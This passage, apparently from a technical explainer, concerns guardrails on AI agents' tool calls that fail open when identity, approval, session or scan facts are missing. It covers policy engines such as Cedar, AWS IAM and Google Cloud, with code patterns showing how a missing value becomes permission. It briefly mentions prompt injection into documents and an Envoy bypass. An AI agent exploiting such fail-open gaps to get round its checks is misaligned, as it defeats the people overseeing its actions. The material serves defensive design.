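# Guardrails that fail open when identity, session or state information is missing

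## What does it mean for a safety check to fail open?

A safety check fails open when it cannot reach a proper decision and the action goes ahead anyway. It fails closed if it blocks the action instead. Engineers use these terms for network equipment and access-control software, and more recently for AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are a model's structured requests for a program to carry out an action, such as sending a file. Models sometimes request the wrong thing, by mistake or because somebody planted instructions in a document they process, and safety instructions in the prompt are weak protection. In a post on its Agent Governance Toolkit, current as of April 2026, Microsoft reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% in a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, where such instructions were the only defence.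 Companies therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside or around the model that can allow, block, alter or hold an input, output or action. To decide, a guardrail needs context, which consists of facts about identity, session, approval, the resource in question and the state of the system.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to write a report on a customer's account and upload it to a folder that the customer can open. The company allows the upload only if the employee works on that account, the agent has permission to upload, a manager has approved the report, and a scan has found no other customer's data in it.

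Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, file systems and outside services. As Microsoft describes it, the agent's client software first receives a list of tools with descriptions. In this example, the model picks the upload tool and fills in its arguments, the file and the folder. The client then sends the request to the tool server, and once the server executes it, the report has left the company. MCP has no built-in step that checks the call against a policy before execution, so a company that wants such a check has to add one.

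That check has two parts, which often run as separate programs. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for access policies, calls them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The enforcement point guards the resource. When a call arrives, it requests a decision from the decision point, which evaluates the policy against the facts, and then forwards or refuses the call accordingly. The facts may come from other systems, such as a staff directory or an approval database. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0* (2026) standardises the exchange between the two points, so that neither depends on how the other works. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a working setup for agents in which a proxy named agentgateway enforces the decisions of a remote policy server.

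Designers must choose how much a decision point knows about each call, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) requires a lot. Its request record holds the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identity behind it, the session's history and a timestamp. Identity alone has four layers: the human user, the service account, the particular agent and session, and the privileges attached to each at the time. In Errico's example, the call is an email to an outside partner. The email looks ordinary without the session history, but the full record shows that the user had asked for a sales summary for the company's own leadership and that the agent had just queried the customer database.

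For the report upload, five facts matter, and each can go missing in several ways.

| Fact | Absent | Malformed | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: who asked? | The call carries only the agent's service account | A display name stands where the policy expects an account number | The employee left the account team yesterday, but a cached list still has the name |
| Agent: which one, with what rights? | No agent identifier arrives | The identifier has an old format and matches no entry | An administrator withdrew the upload right after the check last fetched it |
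| Session: what has happened so far? | The session number got lost between client and gateway | The history breaks off in the middle of a record | The history ends before the agent opened a second customer's file |
| Approval: did a manager agree? | No approval record exists | The record does not name a file | The approval covers yesterday's draft |
| Scan result: is the file clean? | The scanner never ran | The check cannot parse the result | The scan predates the last edit |

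### Missing facts, false facts and bad judgement

Context counts as missing when it is absent, malformed, or too old to rely on when the check runs. Stale context is the hardest to spot because it looks valid. An approval of yesterday's draft, for example, has a real manager's name and the right format, and only a comparison with the current file shows that it is out of date. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, advised scepticism towards any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the remembered results must be updated whenever authority changes. Errico similarly requires a system to check that identity claims are fresh and have not been revoked.

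A forged fact is a different problem from a missing one. If an intruder writes a false approval into the approval database, the check finds a well-formed, recent record and applies its rule correctly to false information. Forgery also needs a different defence. Errico recommends chaining the entries of the session log with cryptographic hashes so that later tampering can be detected, but a hash chain doesn't help when an approval never arrived.

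A check that has every fact but judges wrongly is also a different problem from missing context. All five facts about the upload may be accurate, and the report may still go to the wrong company because whoever wrote the policy approved too many destinations. In that case, the policy needs to be improved.

The categories overlap, since an attacker can deliberately cause a fact to go missing. Envoy, a network proxy, can refer requests to an external authorization service, and it has a fail-open setting that lets a request through when that service returns an error. According to an Envoy advisory on GitHub, outside clients could force Envoy to send invalid requests to the service, which got them past the authentication check if the operator had turned the setting on. The operator had presumably chosen it with accidental outages in mind.

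### What a check can do when it cannot decide

When the upload's scan result is missing, a check that fails open lets the report go to the customer, while one that fails closed blocks the upload and sends the agent a refusal. Some systems can also fail stale, which means they keep using the last configuration or decision known to be good. For example, a gateway that has lost contact with its policy server might reuse this morning's decision for the same employee and folder. The check can also hold the upload and ask a person.

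A check that fails stale relies on an old answer, which may no longer be right. Saltzer and Schroeder described the dilemma this creates when an owner revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may severely disrupt the work.

A system can instead ask a person to decide, and Errico describes two ways to do this. In a "step-up", the system pauses the action for human approval. In a "defer", it suspends the action until more information, new constraints or a human decision arrives. Errico prescribes deferral when context is insufficient or conflicting. Both need someone to respond. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and Errico cites research in which overloaded reviewers begin to approve requests without properly checking them. If nobody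 replies, the system must eventually refuse or allow the held upload, so the designer still has to choose whether the check fails open or closed.

Products and standards differ in how they handle the choice between failing open and failing closed. Agentgateway, Posta writes, rejects a call by default when the policy server is unreachable or "returns garbage", but the operator can configure it to let the call through. The OASIS draft includes an "Indeterminate" result alongside permit and deny, but does not define what its basic enforcement point does with that result. In an older OASIS mailing-list exchange, *Base and Permit-biased PEPs*, one participant understood a "permit-biased" enforcement point to permit a request even when no answer comes back. Errico's specification is inconsistent on this point. Its first conformance requirement forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation,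 but its design for checks embedded in the agent's own code makes failing open a configurable option and only recommends failing closed.

When the report goes out unscanned, the company has suffered a protection loss, meaning that a sensitive action took place without the safeguard its workflow required. This is true even if the report happens to contain nothing sensitive, and the same fault will let the next file go out unscanned too.

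### Loud and quiet versions of the same failure

Suppose the scanner crashes before it reaches the report. In one version of the system, the decision point requests the scan result, receives an error and passes an error to the gateway. The operator has set the gateway to fail open, so the upload proceeds. The log records the time and cause of the error, and a monitoring system can raise an alarm when many such errors occur.

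In another version, the code catches the scanner's error and returns an empty list of findings. The policy allows files with no findings, so the decision point returns a normal "allow", and the log entry looks exactly like the entry for a file that the scanner had read and cleared. The customer receives the same unscanned report in both versions, but here the failure is quiet, meaning that it produces a normal-looking result and no alert that anyone acts on.

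According to Envoy's *External Authorization* documentation, the "ok" counter records requests that the authorization service allowed, and "failure_mode_allowed" records errors that Envoy let through because of the fail-open setting. An operator could find the upload with the visible error under "failure_mode_allowed", but the upload with the swallowed error would be counted under "ok" with the legitimate requests.

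Because the error was swallowed, switching the gateway to fail closed would not have stopped that upload. Agentgateway's setting, for instance, applies when the policy server is unreachable or its answer breaks the protocol, so it does not affect a well-formed "allow". A system can therefore fail open even when every gateway is configured to fail closed, because the missing fact is turned into a permission before the gateway receives an answer. A specification's defaults can cause this as well as a careless programmer. In the OASIS draft, a missing attribute produces an empty collection unless the policy author asks for an "Indeterminate" result.

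### Fail-safe defaults and CWE-636

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for failing closed. Their eight design principles include fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They wrote that a system should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The system denies access by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. Today this is usually called default deny.

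The difference can come from how the scan rule is written. One version allows the upload only if the result is "clean", and another blocks it only if the result is "sensitive". The two rules do the same thing as long as the scanner always returns one of those words. If it returns no result, the first rule blocks the report and the second sends it.

Saltzer and Schroeder prefer the first kind of rule because its mistakes are easier to discover. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon detects. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a mistake tends to let them in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Quick detection depends on a user who wanted the access and complains, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody waiting. Even so, someone will eventually notice that a report never arrived, but may never notice one that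 should not have been sent.

Default deny has limits, though. It would not have caught the swallowed scanner error, because a policy explicitly permitted files with no findings. It can also fail when a policy engine ignores a blocking rule that it cannot evaluate and another rule permits the action. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles were not absolute and served best as warnings.

The corresponding entry in today's catalogues is *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities in software and hardware. It covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", keeping things running and saving on administration and support. It warns that, at the least,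 administrators end up with a false sense of security. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the interface that needs it. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting to every interface, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE suggests limiting the table entries for each interface, so that a problem on one leaves the others working normally.

CWE-636 is broader than the definition of failing open above in that it includes falling back to weak encryption. It is also narrower because it concerns what the design requires, whereas the swallowed scanner error is a coding mistake. MITRE observed in 2008 that most publicly reported cases came from implementation errors. It knew of few design cases then, because design problems are hard to fix and rarely become public. By late August 2026, the vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Not Failing Securely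 ('Failing Open')* listed 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636. One entry concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost "could fall open when channel type was missing". That entry duplicated another advisory and has since been withdrawn, so 129 is a rough count, but the flaw it describes is a clear example of failing open when information is missing.

### Fire exits and vaults

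"Fail-safe" means opposite things in different trades. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default denies access, but a fail-safe lock is unlocked when it has no power, and one that stays locked is called "fail secure", according to NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020). "Fail open" and "fail closed" avoid the confusion because they describe what happens to the action without implying whether that is good.

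Whether a door should fail open depends on what it protects. The US workplace safety regulator, in OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. It also bans any device or alarm on the door that could restrict emergency use if it failed. A vault, by contrast, should stay locked to people outside when the power fails. An NIH bulletin requires doors to high-value or hazardous areas, including biocontainment laboratories, to be fail secure while still meeting the rules for getting out.

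Both demands can apply to a single door. iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) notes that the two terms typically describe only the outside of the door, and that most products of either type let people leave. In a power cut, a typical fail-secure door stays locked to someone arriving with a key card but opens for someone walking out.

A guardrail can fail open for some actions and closed for others. If scan results are unavailable, a gateway could block an agent from uploading customer reports but still let it withdraw a sharing link it created by mistake. The upload puts data at risk and can usually wait, while blocking the withdrawal would leave data exposed for longer. Blocking every action can also cause an outage.

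## How does a missing value turn into permission?

When a value is missing, ordinary code often ends up allowing the action. The swallowed scanner error in the report upload was one example. In other cases there is no error, because the code runs exactly as its author wrote it. The same few patterns appear in application code and in policy languages, and each can look reasonable to a reviewer.

### Five patterns in code

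The examples below use facts like the ones the report upload depends on. In each of them, "allowed" sends the report to the customer.

An error handler can return the permissive answer:

```
try:
    findings = scan(file)
catch error:
    return "allowed"
```

The author probably didn't want a scanner outage to stop the sales team. But the handler catches every error, so a file that crashes the scanner also gets through. Some products offer this behaviour as a setting. *Failure policy*, a documentation page for a tool that authorizes requests, describes two values. "Fail", the default, denies the request when an error occurs, and "Ignore" allows it. The setting applies to runtime errors, expressions that don't parse and misconfigured policies. An operator who chooses "Ignore" to handle outages therefore also accepts that a typo in a policy can let requests through.

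An empty value can switch off a comparison:

```
if approval.file_id is not empty and approval.file_id != file.id:
    return "blocked"
return "allowed"
```

Programmers add guards like "is not empty" to prevent crashes or because older records lack the field. Here, the guard makes an approval without a file number count as approval of every file.

A "not equal" test succeeds when there is nothing to compare:

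```
if user.status != "suspended":
    return "allowed"
```

If the staff directory returns no status, the upload proceeds because the missing value is not equal to "suspended". In the same way, an unscanned file got past the rule that blocked only files marked "sensitive".

A test on every member of a list succeeds when the list is empty:

```
if every label in file.labels is in approved_labels:
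    return "allowed"
```

A rule such as "allow if every label is public" lets through a file that has lost its labels. A statement about every member of a set is false only if some member breaks it, so any such statement about an empty set is true, or what logicians call vacuously true. The rule "block if any label is secret" also lets the file through, because an empty list contains no secret label.

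Finally, a program can drop a prohibition that it cannot evaluate:

```
for rule in prohibitions:
    try:
        if rule applies to request:
            return "blocked"
    catch error:
        continue
if any permission applies to request:
    return "allowed"
return "blocked"
```

After an error, "continue" moves on to the next rule, so a prohibition that fails this way has no effect. A matching permission can then apply, even though the loop gives prohibitions priority over permissions and the last line is a default deny.

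The error handler and the dropped prohibition both begin with an error that the program could log. The empty field, the "not equal" test and the empty list produce no error, so an operator who monitors error rates will not find them.

### The admin endpoint in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source language for access policies developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), drops prohibitions by design. AWS's *Limitations* describes how Cedar policies govern agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* explains how a tool call becomes a Cedar request in that agent framework. The user is the "principal", the tool's name is the "action", and the tool's arguments go into a record called the context, along with session data such as the hour, the number of calls so far and the user's role.

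Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the decision rule in pseudocode. Cedar evaluates the relevant policies and allows a request if at least one permit policy and no forbid policy is true. Otherwise, it denies the request.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on pitfalls for policy authors, describes a system in which anyone may connect to any endpoint, except that the admin endpoint accepts only connections from the admin network. In outline, the two policies are:

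```
permit: anyone connects to any endpoint

forbid: anyone connects to the admin endpoint,
        unless context.viaAdminNetwork == true
```

The application sets the flag to true for connections from the admin network and omits it for all others, where the policy's author expected it to be false. When a policy reads an attribute that does not exist, Cedar raises an error and the policy "is ignored" in the final decision (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Cedar's security guide calls this skip-on-error.

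| Flag in the request | What happens to the forbid policy | Decision on the admin endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True | Its exception holds, so it does not apply | Allow |
| False | It applies | Deny |
| Absent | It raises an error and Cedar skips it | Allow |

A connection from outside the admin network therefore gets the same decision as one from inside. A tester who sets the flag to true and then to false sees the correct decision both times, and would find the fault only by leaving the flag out.

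Cedar records the error in the diagnostics it returns with every decision. These list the policies that determined the result and any that failed. But the Rust API documented on docs.rs keeps errors separate from the decision, so an application that reads only "Allow" or "Deny" will miss them.

Many other languages would have given the missing flag an empty value, null. Cutler and colleagues considered this but decided not to repeat what they call a "billion dollar mistake". With null, this policy would have failed closed, because null is not equal to true and the exception would not have applied. But a policy that forbids access when a user's status equals "suspended" would have failed open without an error, because null is not equal to "suspended". With Cedar's choice, both policies fail open, but both produce an error.

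Cedar is more lenient about missing group membership records. In the same paper's sample application, a to-do list, any user may create a list, but a forbid policy stops interns. The policy checks whether the user belongs to the interns' team. If the application supplies no record of the user's teams, the check returns false rather than an error. The forbid policy then doesn't apply, so an intern can create a list, and the diagnostics show no errors. Cutler and colleagues say Cedar tolerates missing records to minimise the data an application must supply for each decision.

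### Why default deny does not help

Cedar denies requests by default, and its developers, Cutler and colleagues, proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They showed that Cedar denies a request if no permit policy evaluates to true or if any forbid policy does. In the admin-network example, a permit policy evaluated to true and the only forbid policy raised an error. Both theorems still hold there, so proofs about incomplete requests need a different kind of theorem.

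A default applies only when no policy matches the request. A permit that covers "any endpoint" matches every connection, so the default deny never applies and only the forbid policy protects the admin endpoint. A system with a broad permit and a list of prohibitions therefore allows by default in practice, whatever the policy language's default is.

Cedar's designers encourage such combinations. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which Jane accidentally lets her friend Alice view a photo of a receipt. A forbid policy, which AWS describes as a guardrail, overrides Jane's mistake because the photo is tagged "private". If the photo's record reached Cedar without its tags attribute, the policy would raise an error when it tried to read the tags, Cedar would skip the policy, and Alice could view the receipt.

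Skipping has the opposite effect on a permit policy. One Cloud Please gives the example of a login policy that admits users from the primary site, and admits an emergency account from anywhere. Whoever wrote the policy misspelled the attribute that identifies the emergency account. Cedar does not evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so logins from the primary site work and nobody sees an error. When the primary site is down and an administrator tries the emergency account, Cedar evaluates the misspelled attribute, skips the permit and denies the login, so the policy fails closed.

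Writing the admin-network rule as two permissions would make use of this difference. One would permit connections to ordinary endpoints, and the other would permit connections to the admin endpoint if the flag is true. When the flag is missing, Cedar skips the second permission and, because no other permission covers the admin endpoint, denies the connection by default. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion.

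The rewritten rule doesn't protect the admin endpoint if another team later adds a broad permit for all endpoints. A working forbid policy would override that permit. For something as sensitive as an admin endpoint, it makes sense to use both a forbid and restricted permits, which protect against missing facts.

### The case for skipping policies that fail

Cedar's developers chose skip-on-error deliberately. According to a comment in the source code, they debated other modes for handling such errors, but skipping is currently the only one, and the code leaves room to add more. The comment does not give their reasons, but skipping fits well with several of their published design goals.

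One of these goals is to keep policies independent of one another. According to the security guide, evaluating one policy cannot affect the evaluation of another, and AWS stresses that the order of evaluation doesn't change the result. If any error led to a denial instead, a typing mistake in a single policy that covered every user and resource could make the application deny every request, including those that correct policies permit.

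Another goal is speed. Cedar can decide a request by looking at a "slice" of the policies, and Cutler and colleagues proved that the request could not have satisfied any policy outside the slice. The theorem does not rule out that such a policy would have raised an error. With skip-on-error this doesn't matter, since skipped and unsatisfied policies both add nothing to the decision. If errors led to denials, a slicing method would also have to include every policy that would raise an error. Cedar's basic method probably does this already, because it selects policies by user and resource, which Cedar checks before any condition that could fail. But Cutler and colleagues also mention methods that would select policies by their conditions, and the extra requirement could be a real constraint on those.

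These arguments are stronger against turning every error into a denial than against a narrower rule that would treat a failed forbid as if it applied and still skip a failed permit. Under the narrower rule, a broken forbid could block only requests within the policy's stated scope, which its author had already thought of forbidding in some circumstances. That could still cause a serious outage if the policy covered every request. Google Cloud uses roughly this rule for its deny policies.

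Cedar's developers have turned down a change to the language because skipping a policy can make a system fail open. In June 2023 they accepted a proposal, published among Cedar's design documents, to reject stray spaces in certain names that applications pass to Cedar as text. They considered rejecting such spaces inside policies too, but a customer might have had a forbid policy with an accidental space in it. After the change, that policy would have raised an error and Cedar would have skipped it. According to the proposal, the system "could fail open" as a result, and the risk was "too great".

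### Schemas and presence tests

The remedy that Disselkoen and colleagues recommend is to find the fault before the policy goes into use. Cedar has a validator, which compares policies with a schema. The schema lists the kinds of users, resources and actions in the application, along with their attributes and the type of each attribute. If the schema marks the admin-network flag as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the flag without first testing whether it exists. The author then has to write something like this:

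```
forbid: anyone connects to the admin endpoint,
        unless context has viaAdminNetwork
               and context.viaAdminNetwork == true
```

When the flag is missing, the first half of the exception is false and Cedar never evaluates the second half, so the exception does not apply and the forbid policy blocks the connection. The corrected version in One Cloud Please's post also leaves out the admin endpoint, so anyone who copies it will block every action from outside the admin network. Developers can also fix the problem in the application by always setting the flag to true or false.

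There is good evidence that the validator works. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy it accepts will never raise a type error, and they count reading a nonexistent attribute as a type error. They found and fixed four bugs in the validator while working on the formal model and the proof. They also test the production code against the formal model with millions of random inputs a day.

However, the guarantee holds only if requests also match the schema. Cedar has tools to check this, but the application has to call them. In an example from Cedar's validation guide, the schema requires a "name" for every employee, but the application sends "firstName". A policy that passed validation then fails when it reads the name, and Cedar ignores the policy. The admin-network rule can fail in the same way. If the schema requires the flag, the validator accepts the original policy without a presence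 test, and the original failure returns when an application omits the flag.

Even a valid policy can produce errors. If a request refers to a user or resource for which the application supplied no record, any attempt to read that user's or resource's attributes will fail. The checks on requests don't confirm that these records exist. Very large numbers can also cause an overflow. A change to the schema can invalidate policies that passed earlier, so the guide strongly recommends reviewing existing policies after each change.

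Presence tests have a trap of their own. The validator makes the author test whether a value exists, but it can't know what the author wants to happen when it doesn't. The following two policies both pass validation:

```
forbid when   context has flag and context.flag == false
forbid unless context has flag and context.flag == true
```

The two policies behave identically when the flag is present. If the flag is missing, the first policy doesn't apply and the second blocks the request. The first is arguably worse than the policy that caused the original problem, because it fails open without leaving an error in the diagnostics.

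A Cedar design document from 2023 contains a policy that forbids users from acting on other people's private resources. The policy first checks whether the resource has an owner and a privacy setting, and the document notes that it is "a no-op" for resources without those attributes. This is sensible for resources that never have owners, such as an application as a whole, but the policy would also fail to block access to a private file that had lost its privacy setting.

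An application can also add its own safeguard after Cedar has decided. One Cloud Please suggests changing an "Allow" to a denial whenever the response contains errors. This closes the admin endpoint, but it brings back the outages that Cedar avoids by skipping failed policies, because an error in an unrelated permit would also cause a denial. Since the diagnostics identify the failed policies, the application could instead deny only when one of them is a forbid. Neither approach would detect the missing record of an intern's teams, because it causes no error.

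For agents, whether a missing fact blocks or permits an action depends largely on where the fact goes in the request. In the integration that Classmethod describes, the agent cannot use any tools if the software cannot identify the user, so a missing identity fails closed. But the number of calls so far is part of the context. If that number were missing, a policy that forbids sending email after the tenth call would have no effect on the decision, unless the integration checked for errors.

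### The same rule in AWS IAM

AWS controls access to its cloud services with Identity and Access Management (IAM), which is older than Cedar. Like Cedar, IAM denies by default and lets prohibitions override permissions. But when a fact is missing, IAM usually doesn't raise an error. Instead, each comparison operator returns a fixed result, which AWS documents in *IAM JSON policy elements*.

IAM policies can check "condition keys", which are named facts about a request. Many keys exist only for certain requests, so missing values are routine. A companion page in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the example of a rule that lets users remove their second login factor only if they used it within the past hour. A request made with a long-term access key doesn't record when the second factor was used. IAM treats the missing value as a mismatch, so the rule grants nothing.

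To write the admin-network rule in IAM, this example uses a condition key that has the value "true" for requests from the admin network and is absent from all others. Each IAM statement has an effect, Allow or Deny, which applies if its conditions are true. The table shows the result for a request without the key. The Allow column assumes no other statement grants access, and the Deny column assumes another statement grants it broadly.

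| Operator | Answer when the key is absent | Request under an Allow statement | Request under a Deny statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | False | Blocked | **Allowed** |
| `StringNotEquals` | True | **Allowed** | Blocked |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | True | **Allowed** | Blocked |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | True | **Allowed** | Blocked |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | True | **Allowed** | Blocked |
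| `Null` set to "true" (the key must be absent) | True | **Allowed** | Blocked |
| `Null` set to "false" (the key must be present) | False | Blocked | **Allowed** |

No operator fails closed in both Allow and Deny statements when the key is absent. An operator that evaluates to true without the key fails open in an Allow statement and closed in a Deny statement, and one that evaluates to false does the reverse. A reviewer therefore cannot judge an operator without checking whether its statement allows or denies access.

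An author could write the admin-network rule as "deny if the flag is not equal to true" or as "deny if the flag equals false". The first version uses `StringNotEquals` and blocks requests without the flag, while the second uses `StringEquals` and lets them through. AWS's documentation includes an example of the second kind, which denies copying stored files if the key for a secure connection is "false". According to AWS's table of results, this statement does not match if the key is missing, so any broad grant of access would still apply. That may be harmless if AWS always supplies the key, but an author who copies the pattern for an optional key will fail to deny requests that lack it.

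The `IfExists` operators skip the comparison when the key is absent, so they are an official version of the "is not empty" guard. AWS shows why they are needed with a policy that should let a user launch only certain types of virtual machine. Launching a machine also involves disk images, login keys and security groups, and IAM checks the policy against each of them. These resources have no machine type, so the plain comparison fails closed and the user cannot launch anything. With `StringLikeIfExists`, IAM checks the type only where there is one.

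`ForAllValues` is meant for keys that can hold several values, such as the tags in a request, and it returns true when there are no values. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* warns that the operator can be "overly permissive" in an Allow statement and says to add a `Null` condition that requires the key to be present. Its example policy lets users delete only two particular tags from a server. With the extra condition, a request that lists no tags does not match.

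Requiring the key to be present would do harm in a Deny statement. A statement applies only when all its conditions are true, so the Deny would no longer apply when the key is absent. Blocking those requests requires a separate Deny statement that applies when the key is absent. This also closes the gap that `ForAnyValue` leaves in a Deny statement, because that operator is false when the key is absent.

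AWS's documentation contradicts itself on one of these cases. It uses a Deny statement with `ForAllValues:StringNotLike` to keep users away from storage outside their part of the organisation, and the table of results lists "No match" for a request without the key. Under AWS's general rule, the condition should be true. The table's two other results are also the reverse of what the operator's definition gives, so the table is probably mistaken and the general rule correct. Anyone who relied on the table would expect the statement to fail open when it actually fails closed.

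### The same rule in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Deny policies* states that a deny rule applies if its condition is true or if the system cannot evaluate it. If the evaluation fails, the rule therefore still blocks the action, whereas Cedar would ignore the rule.

The admin-network rule does not carry over directly, because conditions in Google's deny rules can only read resource tags, not a flag that describes the network a request came from. A tag is a label that an administrator attaches to a project, folder or organisation. The nearest equivalent is to tag the project that contains the admin endpoint and deny access to everyone outside an administrators' group. The missing fact is then the tag, and the deny rule does not apply if somebody forgets to attach it.

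Google's documentation contains both ways of writing such a rule. One example denies project deletion to everyone except the project administrators if the project has the tag "prod". Another denies deletion unless the project has the tag "test". Only the second rule protects an untagged production project. Google's provision for conditions that it cannot evaluate makes no difference to the first rule, because Google can evaluate whether the project has the tag. The safer rule for the admin endpoint would therefore deny access to every project without the tag "public".

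The network requirement can go into an allow policy instead. Google Cloud's *Overview of IAM Conditions* includes a condition, for services behind Google's access proxy, that grants access only to requests from a company's own network. The grant takes effect only if the condition is true, so a request without the necessary information gets no access from this policy. As in Cedar, this works only if no other policy grants the same access more broadly.

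Google's principal access boundary policies limit the resources that a set of users can reach. An administrator can attach a condition to these policies too, but Google says it enforces the boundary only if the condition is true. Read literally, this means the boundary has no effect when the system cannot evaluate the condition. The same failure would cause a deny rule to apply, even though both exist to restrict access.

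Another approach is to treat errors as separate from both permission and refusal. HashiCorp's Sentinel checks planned changes to computer infrastructure against a company's policies. According to HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*, a check returns "Passed", "Failed" or "Errored". If a company marks a policy as "soft mandatory", a person can override a failed check but not an errored one, because an errored check did not determine whether the change was acceptable. The drawback is that a syntax error in a minor policy can hold up a change until somebody fixes the policy.

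## Can a policy be proved safe against missing information?

Cedar allowed a connection that lacked the admin-network flag, but would have denied the same connection if the flag had been set to false. Access-control researchers have defined a property that guarantees that leaving out information never turns a denial into an approval, and a program can prove that some policies have this property.

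### The safety property

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, call the property safety. An incomplete request, they write, should "only result in a grant of access if the complete one would have". To make this exact, treat a request as a set of facts. Let q be an incomplete request and q′ a request with the same facts and possibly more. A policy p is safe if, for every such pair:

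```
if q ⊆ q′ and p(q) = permit, then p(q′) = permit
```

A policy language is safe if every policy written in it meets this condition. A safe policy never permits a request because a fact is missing, but it may still deny one for that reason, which can hold up legitimate work.

A policy made only of permits with positive conditions is always safe. Suppose the upload policy permits an upload if the request shows that the user works on the account, that a manager approved this file and that the scan result is "clean". If an incomplete request is permitted, it contains all three facts. Any fuller request contains them too, so the same permit applies, and the policy has no prohibition that could override it.

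Adding a prohibition, such as the earlier rule against files labelled "secret", can break the property. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi show that a simplified version of XACML, an OASIS standard for access policies, is not safe, using a policy that denies doctors access to a log and permits everyone else. The policy permits a request that names the log but gives no role, then denies the same request once it includes the role "doctor".

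A negation inside a permit can have the same effect, depending on how the language treats facts missing from the request. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi consider a university that lets anyone who is not a faculty member enrol in courses. If the language treats every unlisted fact as false, a request gets a permit whenever the system failed to find out whether the person was on the faculty. If the request must explicitly state "not faculty", the condition is positive again and the permit is safe. But requests may then have to list many things that are not true of the user, and some will get no decision. In a safe language, according to Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, only a request containing false information can gain undue access, whereas in an unsafe language an incomplete request can too.

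Some policy languages grant access only if first-order logic can prove the permission from the policy and the facts in the request. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proved that these languages are safe, but a request with missing information can still get a permit that the full request would not. Suppose a policy lets faculty members assign grades and forbids students to do so. A request that shows only faculty membership gets a permit. If the person is also a student, the full request contradicts the policy and produces an error, which grants nothing. This does not violate their definition of safety, which treats a request that contradicts the policy as containing no information. The definition in effect assumes that nobody is both a student and a faculty member, but a lecturer studying for a degree is both.

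### Three-valued logic

Ordinary code has only true and false, so it has to treat a missing fact as one or the other. Three-valued logic adds "unknown". The logician Stephen Kleene described two versions. In the weak version, any unknown input makes the result unknown. In the strong version, the result is still true or false when the known inputs are enough to determine it.

| A | B | A and B (weak) | A and B (strong) | A or B (weak) | A or B (strong) |
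|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | **True** |
| False | Unknown | Unknown | **False** | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The order of A and B makes no difference, and when neither is unknown, both versions agree with ordinary logic. Negating an unknown gives an unknown, so "the user is not suspended" is unknown if the staff directory returns no status, whereas the "not equal" test in ordinary code returned true.

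Suppose an upload needs both an approval and a clean scan. The approval record is missing, and the scanner found another customer's data. Strong logic makes the combined condition false, because the upload would fail even with an approval. Weak logic makes it unknown, so the result still shows that something was missing.

*ACaM* (2026), a method for modelling what agent systems can do, uses the strong tables for unresolved conditions. Its analysis relies on the fact that resolving an unknown input may turn an unknown result into a yes or a no, but never changes a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

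*LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for tool-using agents with proofs in Lean, is stricter. It distinguishes an evaluation error from a false result and admits an action only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error. Suppose a rule accepts approval from either a manager or a director, the manager has approved, and the director's record is unreadable. Strong logic would allow the upload, while *LEANGUARD* would presumably block it. Cedar skips a policy that fails to evaluate.

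The tables also don't lead to some conclusions that a person would draw. If one rule lets students read a log and another lets non-students read it, everyone may read it. But in Kleene's logic, "student or not student" is unknown when the status is missing, because the tables use only the truth value of each half and ignore that both halves concern the same fact.

### A document closed to Austrians

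*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) is a policy language built around the difference between a fact that doesn't match and a fact that is missing. Its policies consist of targets, which are conditions that determine when a rule applies, and operators that combine the decisions. If a target is unknown, PTaCL evaluates the policy both with and without the rule applying, and returns the set of decisions that could result.

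Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, illustrate this with an organisation sponsored by Austria and France. Nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For a document from an Austrian, they compare two policies:

| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians, allow everyone else | Allow the French, deny everyone else |
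|---|---|---|
| None | Allow or deny | Allow or deny |
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Allow |

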